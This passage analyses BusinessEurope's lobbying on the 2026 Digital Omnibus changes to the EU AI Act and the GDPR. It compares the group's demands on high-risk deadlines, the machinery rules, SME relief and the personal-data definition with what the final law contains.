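All these numbers are forecasts, because the 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties before they took effect and no company has yet had to meet them in full. Late standards make it hard to predict whether the actual cost will be higher or lower. The 2021 study estimated the cost of the Commission's proposal rather than the final law. Its estimate for paperwork may also be too high, because AI tools can now draft much of a company's technical documentation.

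Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is anecdotal. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer whose production kept stopping at night because animals triggered its safety barriers. It developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, looked at what the AI Act would require, and gave up. If the account is accurate, this is the kind of loss BusinessEurope fears. But the company is anonymous, and one item on its list of requirements, the data protection impact assessment, comes from the GDPR.

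Meyers expects the Act's burden to come more from substantive requirements, such as managing risk, than from reporting. This supports BusinessEurope's complaint that the Commission's targets for administrative costs are too narrow. It also means that large savings would require changing the safeguards.

### Who gains from lighter rules?

Critics can point out that the Act already makes allowances for small firms. The 2024 text gives SMEs free and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, a simplified form for technical documentation, and assessment fees that reflect their size. Companies with fewer than ten staff can use a simpler quality management system. If small firms need more help, lawmakers could extend these provisions without reducing the obligations of large companies such as Google or Bosch.

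There is good evidence that compliance costs small firms more relative to their size. According to the European Investment Bank, compliance staff cost SMEs 1.8% of turnover and large firms 0.4%. Bradford rejects the general claim that regulation holds back innovation, but she concedes that small firms bear a heavier burden. She cites research that found that many apps left Google's app store after the GDPR took effect, and that the law made it harder for young AI companies to obtain data. The largest technology companies, which can most easily afford to comply, may have ended up stronger.

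Bruegel supports BusinessEurope's point that large customers pass their obligations down to small suppliers, and reports that this makes special provisions for SMEs in EU law only partly effective.

But simpler rules for everyone help small firms only where the existing rules burden them. When a duty falls on the provider of a large AI model, small firms that build on the model may benefit. During the 2023 negotiations, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, supported obligations on large model providers so that its members would not have to do the work instead. BusinessEurope was much more wary of such obligations. BusinessEurope, the chambers of commerce and SMEunited, the broader SME confederation, jointly reviewed how the Commission assesses effects on SMEs and judged most of the assessments inadequate. BusinessEurope can therefore claim wide support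 for better analysis of small firms' costs, but small firms don't necessarily share its view of every duty.

BusinessEurope's most direct appeal on behalf of small firms is *Europe pioneered digital regulation. Now it is time to pioneer regulatory maturity* (2026), an open letter of 27 May about the data omnibus. In it, Director General Markus Beyrer claims to speak for more than 20 million enterprises, over three times the number that Eurofound found among BusinessEurope's EU members. He describes the GDPR's burden on a bookshop, a farm and a local gym, then cites the Draghi report for compliance costs of up to €500,000 for SMEs and €10 million for larger organisations.

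Neither figure is much help in estimating a bookshop's costs. The €500,000 comes from a chart of small businesses' GDPR spending in 2019 on the data portal Statista, and the Draghi report uses it as an upper limit. The €10 million comes from a survey by the consultancy PwC, in which 68% of large companies planned to spend between £1 million and £10 million. By the time it appeared in the letter, this range of planned spending in pounds had become a maximum cost in euros. The same footnote in the Draghi report gives an average of about €1.3 million for a company with 500 employees.

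The Draghi report contains stronger evidence, which the letter doesn't use. Economists who compared similar companies in the EU and the United States found that the GDPR led the European companies to store 26% less data and process 15% less. This is a measured effect on business, although one of the law's aims was to limit unnecessary data collection.

### Does the campaign follow its own rules?

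The Commission prepared both digital proposals of November 2025 without a full impact assessment. BusinessEurope supported much of both proposals, although it wants the Regulatory Scrutiny Board to be able to block poorly assessed laws. Critics see a double standard in requiring proof for new protections but not for the removal of old ones.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has examined how the Commission prepared other urgent proposals. Her *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) closed inquiries into the first omnibus, on sustainability reporting and supply chains, and into proposals on farming and migrant smuggling. She found that the procedural failings together amounted to maladministration. The Commission had skipped impact assessments and public consultations on grounds of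 urgency, which its rules did not define. For the first omnibus, it had also given its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft, although even its fast-track procedure allows 48.

The inquiries did not cover the digital proposals, so the finding is not direct evidence about them, but the weakness in the rules applies to any omnibus. In reply, the Commission promised to record and explain its exemptions. It also listed criteria for urgency, including "political context", which the European Ombudsman considered too vague. The Commission also promised to publish its supporting analysis within three months of a proposal. An urgent law such as the stop-the-clock on sustainability can pass in less time, so the analysis could be published after the vote.

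BusinessEurope could argue that a law which removes burdens needs less scrutiny than one which adds them. This is reasonable for a short postponement, which lawmakers can reverse and which costs companies little. It is less convincing for permanent changes to people's rights, because the companies save money while other people bear any harm.

The other defence is that BusinessEurope's opponents are inconsistent too. In its May letter, BusinessEurope accused the Council of removing two parts of the data omnibus for lack of an impact assessment while keeping a third that also lacked one. The Council's drafts dropped a narrower definition of personal data and a provision on using such data to train AI without consent. They kept rules on automated consent signals, which a browser, for example, could use to send a user's privacy choices to websites.

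If BusinessEurope describes the drafts correctly, this is a fair criticism of the Council. BusinessEurope adds that the change to the definition would only write into law what the EU's Court of Justice has already decided. That would mean there is less need for an assessment, but also that companies could expect less new relief. If the objection is valid, the consistent response is to assess all three provisions, which BusinessEurope's letter doesn't ask for.

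## How the AI Act and the data rules were reopened, and what BusinessEurope obtained

Draghi's report of September 2024 criticised parts of the AI Act but did not ask the EU to delay it. It objected to the Act's overlap with the GDPR and to the extra duties for general-purpose models above a fixed threshold of computing power, which some leading models had already passed. BusinessEurope has used the report mainly for broader arguments. The introduction to its January 2026 collection of proposals, for example, takes from Draghi the estimate of Europe's investment gap and the call to cut bureaucracy, but nothing about AI.

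Draghi went further a year later, saying in a speech on 16 September 2025 that the EU should pause the high-risk stage of the Act until it better understood the drawbacks. BusinessEurope had already asked in July for a delay of at least 24 months. Its demand now had the support of someone the Commission could not easily dismiss as a lobbyist.

### From proposal to law

The Commission published both digital proposals on 19 November 2025. In the AI omnibus, it tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, which were still missing. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the duties would start six months after standards and guidelines became available for Annex III systems, and twelve months after for Annex I systems. If the standards were still missing, the duties would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

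In a BusinessEurope press release from the same day, *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025), Markus Beyrer welcomed the new flexibility in the AI Act and asked the co-legislators to strengthen it. He said the package responded to the demands of European business owners and was "not about yielding to external pressure". He didn't say whose pressure he meant, but the US government had been criticising the EU's digital laws for months.

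On 22 January 2026, BusinessEurope (2026) published an "Omnibook" of almost 140 proposals in ten policy areas. BusinessEurope acknowledged the Commission's "unprecedented effort" but said the results did not yet match the scale of the challenge. The Omnibook merged three lists from 2025. It also repeated the request for 24 months, although the Commission had already offered less.

A month later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, joined a meeting of BusinessEurope's Digital Economy Working Group. According to BusinessEurope's *The Digital Rulebook at a turning point* (2026), members explained where they needed quick adoption. Beyrer also offered the group's expertise for the Digital Fitness Check, the Commission's wider review of digital law. BusinessEurope had good access to the Commission, but by then Parliament and the Council were deciding what the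 AI omnibus would contain.

One dispute was whether the new dates should depend on standards. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation and a member of BusinessEurope, argued in its *Position paper Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that companies could not plan around standards that might not arrive. Denmark also supported fixed deadlines, in comments circulated by the Council of the EU. The co-legislators agreed and made the Commission's latest possible dates the fixed deadlines.

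Fixed dates make planning easier, but they fit poorly with BusinessEurope's principle that standards should be ready, with enough time to apply them, before the duties start. If the standards are late again, the duties will still start on schedule.

Negotiators had expected a deal in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that disagreement over the product laws in Annex I delayed it. They reached agreement on 7 May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) records that the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the original Annex III deadline.

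### Demands and results

The table compares BusinessEurope's main requests on the AI Act with the final law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026).

| Request in July 2025 | Result in the 2026 law | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III duties: at least 24 more months | 16 months, to 2 December 2027 | Partly |
| Annex I duties: at least 24 more months | 12 months, to 2 August 2028 | Partly |
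| Radio equipment: Commission should change its reading | Commission's reading largely stands, with an exception for products that need outside assessment only for risks unrelated to health and safety | Partly |
| Critical infrastructure: common EU list and enough time | No list, but about 17 months between the deadline for identifying critical entities and the high-risk duties, instead of one | Partly |
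| General-purpose AI Code of Practice: a grace period | None | No |
| Article 72(3): companies design their own monitoring plans | No binding template, but a voluntary one due by 2 September 2027 | Yes |
| Workplace algorithms: one risk assessment for three laws | Easier cross-references between AI Act and GDPR assessments | Barely |

The postponement allows some products to avoid the high-risk duties even after the new start dates. Under Article 111(2), the duties do not apply to a system that was already on the market when they started, unless its design changes significantly. The new law makes clear that if one unit was sold before the duties started, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A manufacturer that sells its first lift with a particular AI safety component in July 2028 could go on producing that lift for years without meeting the high-risk requirements.

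Software changes more often, so a CV-sorting tool would probably lose this protection sooner. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. But for some products the measure is effectively a lasting exemption, which goes further than an ordinary stop-the-clock delay.

The lack of a grace period for the Code of Practice matters less because the 2024 text already postponed fines for providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. The cross-references in the last row of the table help few of the companies BusinessEurope had in mind, because they concern the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, which mainly public bodies, banks and insurers have to carry out. A delivery platform would usually gain nothing from them, and the Platform Work Directive remains unchanged.

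The law also narrows the term "safety component", on which the classification of AI in products depends. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts, so software that plans a lift's stops to save energy would normally fall outside the high-risk class. But under the next paragraph of the law, any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts. How much the change helps will depend on how authorities apply that exception.

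Some of the most useful relief for small firms was not on BusinessEurope's July list. A quality management system is probably the largest cost for a company starting from nothing, and all SMEs can now use a simplified version, which was previously limited to companies with fewer than ten staff. The law also extends several SME concessions, including simpler technical documentation and a lower cap on fines, to "small mid-caps", firms that have outgrown the SME definition but have fewer than 750 staff.

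The technology associations CCIA Europe and the Business Software Alliance were still disappointed. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, they argued that the deal did little to reduce the practical burden, apart from the delay and a special rule for machinery. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, similarly called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

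### What became stricter

The co-legislators also used the omnibus to add a ban. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. Users break the rule only if they use a system to produce such material.

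Providers of generative AI must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, and they also got less time to comply than the Commission had proposed. For systems on the market before August 2026, the Commission had proposed a deadline of 2 February 2027. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the final deadline was 2 December 2026.

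Another change strengthens a duty that BusinessEurope supported in 2023. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must give it the documentation and technical access it needs to comply, unless the provider has clearly ruled out high-risk use. Suppliers of AI models and components must also agree in writing what help they will give to the maker of a high-risk system. Authorities can now fine companies that break these rules. The change adds to the burden on suppliers but reduces it for the firms that depend on them.

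### Who writes the AI rules for machines?

The law moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply to it directly. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would have amended only the AI Act and a regulation on civil aviation. Parliament and the Council added the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must now write AI requirements into that regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that either institution can block. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

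The European Trade Union Confederation considers this a risk to workers. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe an AI-equipped forklift that should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a person. Nobody can find out afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system caused the failure. They argue that lawmakers have replaced clear requirements with rules that nobody has written yet. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but a standard can only explain how to meet a legal duty, not create one.

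The unions' complaint about a two-year gap is weaker than it looks. The gap comes from the general postponement, so makers of lifts and toys will not have high-risk duties before August 2028 either. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, also requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. And the law requires the Commission to carry over the AI Act's requirements on data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents, among others.

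But that list leaves out Article 26, which sets duties for organisations that use high-risk AI. In the forklift example, Article 26 would require the warehouse's owner to assign competent people to oversee the system and to inform workers before introducing it. General EU workplace safety law still applies to the owner, but the EU did not write it with AI in mind. If the Commission copies only what is on the list, Article 26's protections will disappear for machinery.

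Industry replies that two sets of rules slow certification without making products safer. DIGITALEUROPE's *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026), published in March, warned of overlapping and possibly conflicting paperwork and assessments. It asked lawmakers to move all sectors with existing product safety rules to Section B. The new law's preamble is inconsistent on this point. One passage states that the AI Act complements product law without duplicating it, while another justifies the machinery change by the risk of overlaps.

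The TÜV Association, which represents German testing companies, fears that the change will fragment the rules and create more bureaucracy. Its members earn money from assessing products, but the concern is reasonable, because a company that makes both industrial robots and lifts will find its AI requirements in two different places.

Medical devices, toys and lifts stay in Section A, although DIGITALEUROPE (2026) pointed out that the Commission had proposed moving medical devices out. For these products, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties it can limit because product law already protects people equally well. Limiting duties this way is slower than moving a whole sector, but it would remove duplicate rules without first removing the protection.

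### The data omnibus

BusinessEurope has obtained much less on data protection. The Commission's second proposal would narrow the definition of personal data, make it easier to train AI on personal data without consent, and simplify the reporting of cybersecurity incidents. The proposal was still not law by early December 2026.

The dispute over the definition of personal data is about whose ability to identify a person should count. Suppose a hospital replaces the names in patient records with codes and sends the records to a software company. The hospital can still link each code to a patient, but the company cannot. If the data counts as personal whenever anyone could identify the patients, the company must follow the GDPR. If the test is whether the company itself could realistically identify them, it may not have to.

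BusinessEurope wants the second test written into the GDPR. In its open letter of 27 May 2026, it said that without this change, small firms would have to work through the EU court's judgments on the GDPR themselves. It complained that the Council's cuts were reducing the omnibus to a "symbolic change".

A clearer text would be easier to use than a series of judgments. The main beneficiaries would be companies that receive coded data from others, such as software suppliers, researchers and AI developers, rather than the bookshop, farm and gym in the letter's examples. A gym that tracks attendance knows its members by name, so its records are personal data under either test.

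BusinessEurope's Omnibook (2026) goes well beyond the definition. It proposes that companies report only high-risk data breaches, and that they be allowed to charge for a person's request about their own data, or refuse it, if answering would take disproportionate effort. That would save companies work but weaken people's right to find out what companies know about them.

This GDPR entry was in neither the January nor the July 2025 list, so it probably comes from the December 2025 list, which came out a month after the Commission's proposal. If so, the entry itself can't have shaped the proposal, though BusinessEurope may have made the same requests earlier in other papers. BusinessEurope had been asking for simpler incident reporting since January 2025, so that request could have shaped the proposal.

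### How much was BusinessEurope's doing?

The delay to the high-risk duties is the most visible result, but many others wanted it too. DIGITALEUROPE says it has led industry's calls to simplify the AI Act since early 2025, and it published detailed recommendations that June. In early July, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The German industry federation BDI published *Simplifying the EU’s Digital Rulebook* (2025) on 15 July, two days before BusinessEurope's paper with almost the same title. BDI is a member of BusinessEurope, so the two papers are better understood as parts of one campaign than as independent proposals.

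Late standards would probably have forced some delay without any lobbying. The preamble to the new law cites them as a reason, along with the slow creation of national authorities. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) likewise says the new dates are meant to ensure that standards and other support are ready. The final dates are also the Commission's own, and the delay is well short of the 24 months demanded. Demanding a long delay can still make a shorter one look moderate, but there is no direct evidence that it did so here.

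The change to Article 72(3) is the most likely case of direct influence by BusinessEurope. The preamble to the final law cites companies' need for flexibility as the reason for dropping the binding template, much as BusinessEurope had argued in July 2025. This isn't proof, because the same passage removes two other Commission powers to adopt binding rules, as part of a wider effort to limit such rules to what is strictly necessary. The gain is also modest, since companies must still monitor their systems after sale and have a plan for doing so.

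The machinery change has a weaker connection to BusinessEurope. It fits BusinessEurope's 2021 view that high-risk rules should only fill gaps in product law, but BusinessEurope didn't request it in its July 2025 list. The request appears in the joint industry letter, which is also carried in *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* from the European Round Table for Industry (ERT), a group representing the heads of large companies. Ståhl and Romani attribute the change to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry.

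These groups are hard to separate completely because they coordinate some of their work. BusinessEurope's *Cutting the clutter*, for example, is a shared website that links to several organisations' proposals for reducing burdens, with a disclaimer that the organisations do not necessarily endorse each other's requests.

BusinessEurope's own account doesn't settle the question either. The introduction to its Omnibook says that the Commission and the co-legislators have taken up some of its suggestions, but doesn't specify which ones. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reported that by July 2026, after the AI omnibus had passed, BusinessEurope's director Martynas Barysas was complaining that burden reduction was "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks. BusinessEurope wants further cuts, so it has little reason to publicise how much it has already obtained.
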